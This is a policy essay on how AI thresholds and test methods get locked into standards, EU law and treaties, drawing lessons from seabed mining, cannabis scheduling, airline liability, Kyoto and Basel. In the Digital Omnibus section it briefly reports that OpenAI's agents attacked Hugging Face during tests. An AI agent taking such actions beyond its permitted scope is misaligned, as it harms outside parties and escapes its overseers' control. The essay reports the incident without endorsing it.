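A firmer European harmonised standard may eventually replace the Code. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk can rely on the Code until such a standard is available. Standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company can still use another method but has to prove that it is adequate. A test in a harmonised standard would therefore be hard to avoid in practice, even though the law would not require it. To replace the test, the standards bodies would have to draft and approve a new version of the standard, and the Commission would have to publish a reference to it.

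The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their work is behind schedule, which is one reason the EU postponed its rules for such systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The delay leaves people without the rules' protections for longer, but it gives the drafters time to learn from the tests that have failed since 2024.

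International standards currently specify much less. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and auditing its own work. It does not prescribe a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which is reasonable for management procedures but far too slow for a benchmark.

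The international network of AI safety institutes has no power to impose a test. Its members are government bodies that compare methods and run joint exercises, and they can change a method whenever they agree to. Their work can still affect companies indirectly through the EU Code. When identifying risks, the Code's signatories must consider relevant information from the network if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose. This duty does not require them to use the network's tests.

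Other rule-makers can copy a method from any of these places, as they have copied thresholds and definitions. Faveri, Shank and colleagues note in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025) that copying simplifies matters but "further ingrains existing rules".

### Can a rule require good testing without naming a test?

Regulators do need some common tests. If every developer chooses its own, nobody can tell whether one model is more dangerous than another, or whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's. Even the old driving cycle made comparison possible. Researchers could measure how far the official figures had drifted from reality only because every car went through the same test.

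In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue for shared technical standards because a system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so companies repeat assessments, which is hardest on small firms. They propose a machine-readable label that reports bias, energy use and the origins of the training data, with numbered versions so that the format can change. They acknowledge that dominant companies can capture standards and use them to keep out competitors.

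Their treatment of bias shows how hard it is to make reporting both flexible and comparable. Developers would have to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, but could choose which, because no single definition of fairness is right for every case. Two companies could both comply using different measures, and a buyer couldn't compare them. Numbered versions don't fully solve the problem either. As the car targets showed, when a legal limit depends on a score and the test changes, somebody has to work out what the old limit means on the new test, and companies have an interest in the answer.

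The EU Code avoids locking in a particular test method by requiring the state of the art, but this requirement is vague. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of five. A developer that allows a single attempt will report a success rate of 20 percent. One that allows five attempts and counts any success will report about 67 percent, if the attempts are independent, because the chance of five failures is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Both developers can defend their method, but a reader who sees only the scores would think the models were very different.

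Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, report about their methods with the Code's requirement. It cites tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks that allowed five attempts. A requirement to match what a capable attacker could do should rule out tests that allow only one attempt in most cases, since attackers can try again, but it doesn't settle whether tests should allow five attempts or five thousand.

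Someone therefore has to decide what counts as the state of the art. If the companies decide, the standard may drift towards whatever most of them already do. The AI Office can now challenge them by evaluating models itself, using tests that developers have not seen and so could not tune for. But it needs enough skilled staff to do this, and a company facing a fine could argue that experts disagreed at the time about the best method.

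It seems better to keep test methods out of the binding text and put shared tests in a document that a technical body can revise quickly. Regulators would still need other evidence, because a single worldwide test would give every country the same blind spots, as common risk models did for banks.

The EU now does something similar with cars. It kept a shared laboratory test, but since 2021 new cars with combustion engines have had to carry meters that record how much fuel they use on the road. Díaz and colleagues used readings from about 8 million cars, and the Commission has to consider whether, from 2030, to adjust manufacturers' results for the gap between laboratory and road figures. The nearest equivalent for AI is comparing test results with incidents and behaviour after release, which the Code already requires developers to monitor. This comparison works better for common failures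 than for rare ones.

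## Why treaties are harder to revise than domestic law

Governments that write an AI threshold or test method into a treaty can change it only by making another agreement. Articles 39 to 41 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set the rules for changing a treaty that has no amendment procedure of its own.

Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, every party has the right to be notified of a proposed amendment and to help negotiate it. The amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a state that does nothing remains bound by the original treaty. Article 41 lets a smaller group change the treaty among themselves, as long as the treaty doesn't prohibit this, the other parties' rights and duties stay the same, and the change is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

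### One treaty with two versions

Suppose ten countries agree to test every AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Years later they negotiate an amendment that raises the threshold to 10^26, and six of them accept it. Ten countries make 45 pairs, and the threshold that applies now depends on the pair:

| Pair of countries | Number of pairs | Threshold between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both accepted the amendment | 15 | 10^26 FLOP |
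| Only one accepted it | 24 | 10^25 FLOP |
| Neither accepted it | 6 | 10^25 FLOP |

Although six of the ten countries accepted the amendment, the old threshold still applies between two thirds of the pairs of countries. Unless it says otherwise, a country that joins later is bound by the amended treaty in its relations with those six and by the original treaty in its relations with the other four.

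Countries can manage two versions of a treaty on something like tariffs, because they can charge each trading partner a different rate. But a country can't test a model for one partner and leave the same model untested for another. The six countries that accepted the amendment still owe the other four a duty to test models above 10^25 FLOP, so the amendment hardly helps them. If they had lowered the threshold to 10^24 instead, they could have gone ahead, because testing more models satisfies both versions. Under the default rules, a group of willing countries can therefore tighten a rule like this one much more easily than loosen it. If they wanted to replace one test with another, they might have to run both.

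### What else makes revision expensive

Many treaties replace the default rules with their own, and some let parties amend technical details much faster. Amending the main text, however, is usually politically difficult. Negotiators often look for wording that every party can accept, which takes longer as the number of parties grows. Each government then has to get the amendment approved at home, which in the United States can mean another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

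Package deals also make individual clauses hard to reopen. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes how the United States and the European Communities concluded the talks that created the World Trade Organization. They withdrew from the old trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and ratified the new one as a "single undertaking". Developing countries had to accept a broad package that favoured American and European interests. Such a package can help countries finish an agreement, but anyone who later wants to change one part has to address the concessions other countries made in exchange for that part.

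Some states also gain from the old text. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a market share, which also determined its votes. Koremenos (2019) explains in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted flexible shares. Kyoto's lists of countries with and without emissions targets created a similar conflict. In an AI treaty, a country whose companies all fell just below the threshold would have good reason to defend it.

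### An amendment that took eight years

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. On 8 December 2012 in Doha, its parties adopted an amendment that set new targets for 2013 to 2020. The protocol's rules required three quarters of the parties, or 144, to accept the change.

Five years later, only 95 parties had accepted the Doha Amendment, according to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 95 Ratifications*. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reported that Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October 2020, within hours of the deadline. After a compulsory 90-day wait, the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed. It applied only to the parties that had accepted it, according to the notice in the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the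 Kyoto Protocol* (2020). By June 2022, 148 of the 192 parties had accepted it.

Most of the parties were developing countries without targets of their own, so they probably saw little reason to hurry, yet the amendment needed their acceptance. The eight-year delay did less damage than one might expect, because governments that had agreed to targets could still pursue them under their own laws. But an AI rule delayed that long would almost certainly be useless by the time it took effect.

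### A treaty that 44 countries can block

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The treaty names 44 countries that had nuclear power or research reactors, and takes effect 180 days after all of them have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Any of the 44 can therefore block it for everyone by not ratifying.

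The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have neither signed nor ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In total, 179 countries have ratified the treaty, but ratifications by countries outside the 44 don't bring it closer to taking effect.

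The treaty's supporters can't amend the rule that keeps it from entering into force, because the treaty allows amendments only after it has entered into force. If three years pass without entry into force, the ratifying states can hold a conference to discuss the problem (UNODA's *History of the Treaty*), but the conference can't waive the rule.

The treaty may still have had some effect. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The end of the Cold War probably explains part of this drop, so it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed. Its inspections remain unavailable, and nobody could send inspectors to check when President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing in late 2025, which both countries deny.

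The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice about entry into force. If the treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, either could block it indefinitely. If it required neither, it could take effect quickly but leave out most of the companies that develop frontier models.

### How fast the United States and the EU changed their rules

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, from 30 October 2023 until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Revoking it required no vote in Congress and no other country's consent. Repealing an act of Congress would have been harder. The revocation removed the order's threshold but did not replace it with a better one.

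EU law is a closer comparison with a treaty because it covers 27 countries. The EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, Parliament and the Council voted on it in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The process took just over eight months, compared with just over eight years for the Doha Amendment. The new text applied throughout the EU immediately, without national ratification.

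Some of the changes were substantive. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but they must take measures to support their learning. The definition of "safety component" now excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. AI in machinery moves largely to the EU's machinery law, under which the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements.

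Other rules stayed much the same but will apply later:

| Rule | Original date | New date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| A supervised test environment, or "sandbox", in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
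| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time and left the AI Act's main problems, which she locates in its design, largely unresolved. In her view, technical standards have to work for fields as different as healthcare and law enforcement, several authorities have overlapping responsibilities, and few developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the compute threshold.

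The delay may help with the standards. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, but one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission already had the power to change the threshold without the Omnibus, so the fact that the threshold was left unchanged isn't evidence that EU law is hard to amend.

The Omnibus also kept the exemption for testing before release. Parliament and the Council signed the final text on 8 July, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during tests. Even a fast revision can fix only the problems that legislators know about and choose to address.

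Civil society groups object to the EU reopening the law at all. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises the weak evidence and the lack of a proper impact assessment. It also objects that companies will have to put less information in the public register when they decide that a system in a high-risk field is not high-risk. It warns that if legislators can reopen a law before it applies, powerful actors can treat its implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". Making laws easier to revise helps people who want to weaken a good rule as well as those who want to fix a bad one.

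### Do treaties really lock states in?

Leaving a treaty is often legally easy. Helfer found that most withdrawal clauses require only advance notice, usually a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties, probably the closest model for a strict AI agreement, tend to require a reason. A typical clause lets a state leave if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests", but the state itself decides whether they have.

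Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. From 1975 on, a state left a treaty every ten days on average. But the withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member. The share was 14 percent for treaties from the first five years after the war, which may mean that states eventually abandon outdated ones.

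These figures don't measure lock-in directly. Some withdrawals were updates, because certain treaties require a state to leave the old version when it ratifies the new one. But the count omits threats to leave and departures from treaties with no express exit clause. A low withdrawal rate is also ambiguous. States may stay because leaving would do them too much harm, because the treaty suits them, or because it requires so little of them that they have no reason to leave.

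Treaty texts suggest that governments try to avoid being locked in. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of 234 UN-registered agreements from 1925 to 2004 on economic, environmental, human rights and security matters. Seventy percent let a state withdraw, and 19 percent have an escape clause, which lets a state set aside a duty in certain circumstances without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

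Most of the agreements had a fixed duration, including more than 80 percent of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book. Governments also revise agreements fairly often. In 2013, 500 new agreements entered into force and states modified another 248. However, both the sample and the 2013 totals include agreements between two countries, which are probably easier to replace than a global treaty.

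Treaty lock-in mostly affects groups of states that want to change a rule for everyone, rather than a single state that wants to leave. A state can leave without anyone's permission, but the old text stays in force for the others, and the departing state loses its vote on any later revision.

Powerful states can sometimes get a treaty revised by threatening to leave, but the same threat from a small country would have much less effect. The United States gave notice that it would quit the Warsaw Convention, which limited airlines' liability for accidents, and cancelled the notice after it got the changes it wanted.

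Making an AI treaty easy to leave would be a poor substitute for making it easy to revise. If a threshold became outdated and the parties couldn't agree on a new one, the countries with the most advanced AI companies could leave. The treaty would then keep its flawed threshold and lose its most important members.

### When difficulty is part of the purpose

Governments have little reason to rely on a promise that another government can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient. If one country makes its companies delay a dangerous model, it wants to know that its rivals will still be doing the same next year. Helfer notes that states invest less in complying with a treaty when they fear that their partners will soon quit. But if leaving is too hard, some states won't join, and others may break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome than they expected.

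States may prefer treaties that are somewhat difficult to leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign new environmental treaties that require a relatively long notice period before withdrawal. A long notice period gives the other parties time to prepare, and it doesn't prevent them from correcting a bad number in the treaty. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to make withdrawal slow than to make revision slow.

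Revision and withdrawal are hard to separate completely. A government that gets a compute threshold raised a hundredfold has escaped most of its obligations without leaving the treaty. If revision is very easy, the other parties have to worry about this kind of escape as well as about withdrawal.

Koremenos describes how limiting the length of a promise can also make it credible. The coffee agreement had an end date, so each country only had to accept its share of the market for a few years. Governments changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the first agreement and the last. The United States disliked interfering with markets but feared that Latin American economies would collapse during the Cold War. It probably would not have joined a permanent agreement. By contrast, a permanent treaty can be so vague that it requires little of anyone.

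Coffee exporters could wait six to eight years between negotiations. A similar interval might suit a basic promise to test dangerous models and let inspectors check the results, but the tests themselves might need more frequent revision.

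## International rules whose numbers and categories proved mistaken

Treaties can keep a mistaken number or category in force long after governments have noticed the mistake. This happened with rules on seabed mining, cannabis, airline accidents and greenhouse gases. Some corrections took less than ten years and one took more than forty.

### Seabed mining: limits on an industry that never arrived

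Governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. Its Part XI covers minerals on the seabed outside any country's jurisdiction, mainly lumps of rock 5 to 10 centimetres across that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. It calls these minerals the common heritage of mankind and puts a new organisation, the International Seabed Authority, in charge of mining them.

Countries that mined the same metals on land feared that prices would collapse. *Production Ceiling Issue* (Herman, 1979) described a dispute between mineral-importing and mineral-exporting countries. Zambia earned 88 percent of its export revenue from these metals and Zaire 64 percent, according to the United Nations' *Possible impact of the convention, with special reference to article 151* (1982).

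Article 151 therefore limited how much nickel seabed miners could produce during roughly their first 20 years. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) preserves the formula:

ceiling = growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before mining starts + 60 percent of the growth since then

Suppose consumption rose from 800,000 to 930,000 tonnes in the five years before mining began, and to 1,250,000 tonnes ten years later. The ceiling would then be the first increase of 130,000 tonnes plus 60% of the second increase of 320,000, or 322,000 tonnes a year. The treaty set aside 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, and capped any single project at 46,500. It also required private miners to share their technology with the Enterprise and with developing countries.

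All this assumed that mining would soon begin. Löf, Ericsson and Löf (2022), in *Marine mining and its potential implications for low- and middle-income countries*, quote a 1977 forecast that full-scale production was five to ten years away. UN officials calculated ceilings for starting dates between 1985 and 1995. If mining began in 1985, the ceiling after 20 years would be between 480,100 and 1,154,800 tons, depending on how fast nickel consumption grew. World nickel consumption in 1980 was about 725,000 tonnes. The officials warned that such a wide range was of little use for policy, and that high costs might keep companies from entering the business quickly.

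Löf and colleagues found that nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially by December 2022. Metal prices had slumped in the early 1980s, and the engineering proved difficult. The rules may also have contributed, because companies were unsure who would have the right to mine. This makes it harder to say how wrong the forecast would have been without the rules.

The treaty's main review clause depended on the same forecast. Article 155, reproduced in *Development of Resources of the Area*, required a conference to reconsider the mining system 15 years after commercial production began. Production didn't begin, so the 15-year period never started. A general review every five years could have recommended improvements but could not rewrite the treaty by itself.

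Governments corrected Part XI because powerful countries stayed out. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) recounts that President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, while most other industrialised states signed but did not ratify it. The UN Secretary-General began informal talks in 1990. They became urgent in 1993, when it became clear that the convention would soon have enough ratifications to take effect without those states. The General Assembly adopted a new agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, less than four months before the convention took effect.

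The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) states that the production limits and compulsory technology transfer "shall not apply". More than sixty states had already ratified the old text, which risked leaving two versions of the treaty in force. To avoid this, the drafters made the agreement and Part XI a single instrument, in which the agreement prevails. Any state that ratified the convention afterwards accepted both. A state that had already ratified could sign the agreement and would be bound a year after its adoption unless it objected. Most states could apply the new terms provisionally in the meantime.

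The ceiling did almost no harm, because there was no seabed nickel production to limit. The greater harm was that industrialised countries stayed outside the whole convention for up to twelve years, including the parts on navigation and fishing that they mostly accepted. The United States has still not joined. The 1994 agreement, which corrected the convention, also wrote a fact about that year into the treaty by reserving a seat on the Authority's council for whichever state had the largest economy when the convention took effect. That state was the United States, which has never used the seat.

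Governments wrote detailed limits on seabed mining before the industry existed, but the Authority may still have no detailed rules when commercial mining begins. Under the 1994 agreement, its council has two years to finish those rules once a state asks for them. Nauru asked in 2021, and the council missed the deadline in 2023. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported that the council delayed the rules again in July 2026. A Canadian firm has applied to mine in international waters under American law, and Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) says the US government should decide by mid-December. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution from such mining. There is much less agreement,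 however, about what that duty requires without the Authority's rules.

### Cannabis: 59 years in the strictest schedule

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs sorts drugs into four schedules. Governments put cannabis in Schedule I, which restricts a drug to medical and scientific use, and also in Schedule IV, alongside heroin. Schedule IV is for drugs that are particularly liable to abuse and harm and have no substantial medical benefits to offset this. A country must ban a Schedule IV drug, except for research, if it thinks a ban is the best way to protect public health.

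In the early 1950s, experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) judged cannabis medicines obsolete, which fairly reflected what doctors prescribed at the time. That judgment became hard to defend in 1985, when the United States approved a synthetic form of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient of cannabis, for nausea caused by chemotherapy. In 1991 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs moved THC, which was covered by a different drug treaty from the plant, to a less strict schedule of that treaty. For the next 29 years, international law treated the plant as having less medical value than its best-known ingredient.

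The commission could have corrected this quickly. Its members, now 53 states, can move a drug between schedules by a simple majority, and no parliament has to ratify the decision. But they can act only on a recommendation from the WHO, which did not formally review cannabis until 2018. In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV. The commission postponed its vote twice before approving the change on 2 December 2020, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention.

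The harm caused by the Schedule IV listing is difficult to estimate because the schedule left much to national governments, whose own laws did more to obstruct research and treatment. Cannabis also remains in Schedule I, so the vote did not legalise it. Uruguay and Canada had already legalised recreational use without a change to the treaty. The 25 votes against suggest that the dispute was only partly about evidence. Some governments worried that a less strict classification would make cannabis look safe, and a medical review can't determine how much weight that concern deserves.

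### Airline accidents: a limit tied to gold

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 capped an airline's liability for the death or injury of a passenger on an international flight at 125,000 gold francs, about $4,900 at the time. Airlines were small, flying was dangerous, and governments feared that one crash could bankrupt a company or make insurance unaffordable. In return for the cap, airlines were presumed to be at fault unless they could prove otherwise. The cap did not apply if the airline was guilty of wilful misconduct.

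The drafters did try to protect the limit from inflation. They defined the franc as a weight of gold, which made the limit worth about 237 troy ounces. When the United States devalued the dollar in 1934, the limit rose to about $8,300. But governments then held the official price of gold at $35 an ounce for decades while wages and other prices rose. By 1955 governments accepted that the limit was too low, and they spent the rest of the century trying to replace it:

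| Year | Measure | Limit per passenger | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1955 | Hague Protocol | About $16,600 | Took effect in 1963, without the United States |
| 1966 | Agreement among airlines | $75,000 | Covered flights to, from or through the United States |
| 1971 | Guatemala City Protocol | About $100,000 | Never took effect |
| 1995 | Agreement among airlines | None | Airlines that joined gave up the limit |
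| 1999 | Montreal Convention | None | Took effect in 2003 |

Airlines made both of the quick changes. They signed the 1966 agreement after the United States threatened to leave the convention, and by 1995 they could insure themselves against much larger claims. The treaty amendments were slower and created different limits for different routes, so the families of two passengers killed in neighbouring seats could face different limits, depending on where each passenger's ticket began and ended.

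Families bore most of the cost. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, relatives in the United States faced the $75,000 limit on damages unless they could prove wilful misconduct. They waited until 1989 for a jury to find that the airline's crew had committed it.

The Montreal Convention makes airlines pay proven damages up to a threshold, originally about $135,000, whoever was at fault. Above that threshold, an airline avoids liability only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The threshold now rises with inflation. The old Warsaw Convention limit would have had to reach roughly $100,000 by 1999 to keep the buying power it had in 1934.

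The rising price of gold would later have made the limit too high. The official price ended in the 1970s, which left courts to decide what a gold franc was worth. Gold passed $4,000 an ounce in 2025, and at that price the 1929 limit would be about $950,000. Indexing keeps a limit up to date only if the index tracks what the limit is meant to measure, and the price of gold tracked poorly what a family loses when someone dies.

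### Climate: the countries on the list

Annex I of the 1992 UN climate convention lists the industrialised countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for countries on that list and almost no others. This division matched the facts reasonably well in 1992, when industrialised countries had caused most past emissions and were causing most current ones.

The facts behind the list changed quickly. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 but never received a target. Singapore and Qatar became richer per person than most countries on the list. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, and its share of the world's fossil-fuel emissions has risen from about an eighth in 1992 to nearly a third.

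The convention required governments to review the lists by the end of 1998, but they could add a country only with its approval. Malta and Cyprus volunteered, while China and the Gulf states had no reason to. Turkey had the opposite problem because, as an OECD member, it was also on a second list, of countries that had to help pay for others' climate policies. Governments agreed to remove it from that list in 2001, and it joined the convention in 2004.

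The Paris Agreement of 2015, adopted nine years after China became the largest emitter, stopped basing targets on the lists and asked every country to set its own target. This only partly corrected the problem, because the lists remain in the convention and countries still argue about which of them should pay.

The lists greatly limited Kyoto's reach. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set limits for industrialised countries but none for developing ones, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. The Doha Amendment set a second round of targets, but the countries with those targets produced only around 15 percent of the world's emissions. Many senators might have opposed Kyoto even with a better list, since they also objected to its economic cost.

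Defenders of the lists have a good argument that they took account of more than current emissions, because countries that grew rich by burning coal have more responsibility for past warming and more money to deal with it. India still has a strong claim to lighter obligations on those grounds. But the convention could have set criteria for income and emissions that countries would meet or stop meeting as they changed. Instead it named countries, and none could be moved to the list with heavier obligations unless it agreed.

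The Kyoto Protocol covered several greenhouse gases, so governments needed a way to add them up. They used global warming potentials, which compare the warming from a tonne of a gas over 100 years with the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the values that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published in 1995, a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC raised this figure to 23 in 2001 and to 25 in 2007, but governments kept using 21 under Kyoto until the end of 2012.

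A country that cut its methane emissions by a million tonnes therefore got credit for 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the 2007 value it would have got credit for 25 million, so the old value understated the cut by 16 percent. The old value for nitrous oxide was slightly too high, at 310 instead of 298. In 2011 governments adopted the 2007 values for emissions from 2013 onwards. The new methane value was out of date in its first year, because the IPCC raised it to 28 in 2013.

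Freezing the values was probably still right. If they had changed halfway through, every country's target would have changed too, much as Europe's car targets had to change with the new driving test. The drafters limited the damage by freezing the values only until the next set of targets.

### What kind of mistake each one was

The time between noticing a mistake and agreeing on a correction varied widely. The starting dates below are judgements and could reasonably be several years earlier or later.

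| Rule | Mistake evident by | Correction agreed | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seabed production limits | 1987, when the forecast of 1977 ran out | 1994 | 7 years |
| Climate country lists | 2006 | 2015, in part | 9 years |
| Methane's warming value | 2001 | 2011 | 10 years |
| Cannabis in Schedule IV | 1985 | 2020 | 35 years |
| Airline liability limit | 1955 | 1999 | 44 years |

The cannabis rules could be changed by a majority vote, yet correcting them took 35 years, compared with seven for the seabed rules, which needed a new treaty. The seabed negotiators had a deadline and knew that the richest countries would stay out if they missed it. The cannabis rules had no deadline for correction, and the only body that could start the process didn't do so for decades. The EU's compute threshold has no review date either.

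Part XI rested on a wrong forecast, and updating its numbers would not have helped. Its nickel formula was elaborate and quite well designed, and it already updated itself using the latest 15 years of consumption, but the problem it was meant to solve did not exist. The 1994 agreement deals with this kind of mistake better by letting the Authority's institutions grow as the industry does. An AI treaty could likewise settle now who will write the rules for, say, AI systems that run companies, and leave the rules themselves until such systems are closer.

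The airline limit had no working index to adjust it over time. A fixed compute threshold has the same weakness, and an attempt to fix it could easily repeat the mistake made with gold by choosing the wrong index. For example, a threshold tied to the largest training run would track the industry's growth instead of the danger from any given model.

The classification of cannabis and the climate convention's country lists both stayed in place after the facts behind them had changed. The climate convention listed the countries by name in its text. The drug treaty had a sensible test for its strictest schedule, but cannabis stayed there because nobody applied the test again. An AI rule that lists high-risk uses therefore needs both good criteria and someone with a duty to check the list, including the entries that nobody is complaining about.

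### The problem with choosing failures

These cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they show how a mistake can survive in a treaty but not how often that happens. A selection of four successes could make early rules look wise.

Before the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, clerks at some European borders had to write out each message and hand it to colleagues on the other side. Under the convention, twenty states agreed to use Morse code on international lines, simplify their charges and protect the secrecy of messages. Sharing a code mattered more than having a perfect one, because a slightly better code would have been useless if the next country couldn't read it. The states met again in 1868 to revise the rules, and their union survives as the International Telecommunication Union. But by 1865 the telegraph had been in commercial use for more than 20 years, and groups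 of states had already tried out shared rules, so although the convention was early for a treaty, it came fairly late in the technology's development.

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had adopted them widely. The ban set no threshold that could go out of date. No army is known to have made much use of the weapons since, but it is hard to know how much of that is due to the ban, because armies may not have wanted them very much.

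Nanomaterials show what can go wrong without an early definition. They are made of extremely small particles, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. The EU's main chemicals law of 2006 had no specific provisions for them. The EU then defined them one way in its cosmetics rules in 2009 and another way in its food-labelling rules in 2011. That year the Commission recommended a common definition, which required at least half of a material's particles to measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Many companies had no reliable way to count the particles, so the EU had to fund the NanoDefine project to develop one. Specific reporting duties for nanomaterials under the chemicals law did not apply until 2020.

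Faveri and colleagues use NanoDefine as a case study in their report on AI rules, and one of their lessons is to set standards for definitions and measurement early. The case supports that advice, provided that the definition arrives together with a way to measure what it covers. It also supports caution about promised reviews, because the Commission planned to review its definition by the end of 2014 but didn't publish a revised one until 2022. Regulators could depart from the definition in the meantime because it was only a recommendation.

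A fair sample would include rules regardless of how they turned out. Researchers could list every numerical limit and fixed category in a large set of treaties as first adopted, pick some at random, and check each one after, say, 10 and 20 years. They would need to decide beforehand what counts as a mistake, or they might count a limit as an error when governments tightened it because it was working. This question would arise with the ozone treaty, which governments tightened repeatedly.

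Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements would be a reasonable place to start estimating how often international rules prove mistaken, though her published findings on exit and duration don't show whether the numbers in those agreements were right. The sample would also have to be fairly large, because if 10 out of 50 rules proved mistaken, the true share could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percent.

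Even a perfect sample of treaties would omit the cases where governments made no rule. To compare early action with waiting, researchers would also need a list of technologies that raised serious concerns early on, whether or not a treaty followed. They could then count the cases where harm occurred without a rule, as well as those where governments made a rule and no harm occurred.

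## The Basel accords and the shared failure of bank risk models

When many countries share a flawed rule, the organisations that follow it can fail at the same time. Something like this happened to banks in 2007 and 2008, after regulators around the world had spent two decades telling them to measure risk in much the same way. The regulators were following the Basel accords, a series of agreements on how much capital a bank must have. The accords are not a treaty, so a flawed rule can evidently spread between countries without one.

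### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it doesn't have to repay, mostly shareholders' money and profits it has kept. Suppose a bank has lent $100, using $92 from depositors and other creditors and $8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders lose $5 and the depositors lose nothing, but if the loss is $10, the bank can't pay back everyone it owes. Shareholders usually prefer less capital than regulators do, because the same profit is then a larger return on their money.

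The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, issued the first accord in 1988. Its opening sentence, which Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015) reproduces, gives the aim as "international convergence" of capital rules. The committee wanted safer banks, and it also wanted to stop countries with lax rules from giving their own banks an advantage. It set the minimum at 8 percent of a bank's assets, after adjusting each asset for risk:

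capital required = 8 percent × risk weight × value of the asset

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital needed for 100 | Amount that 8 of capital can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business loans | 100% | 8 | 100 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 4 | 200 |
| Top-rated mortgage securities | 20% | 1.6 | 500 |
| US government bonds | 0% | 0 | No limit |

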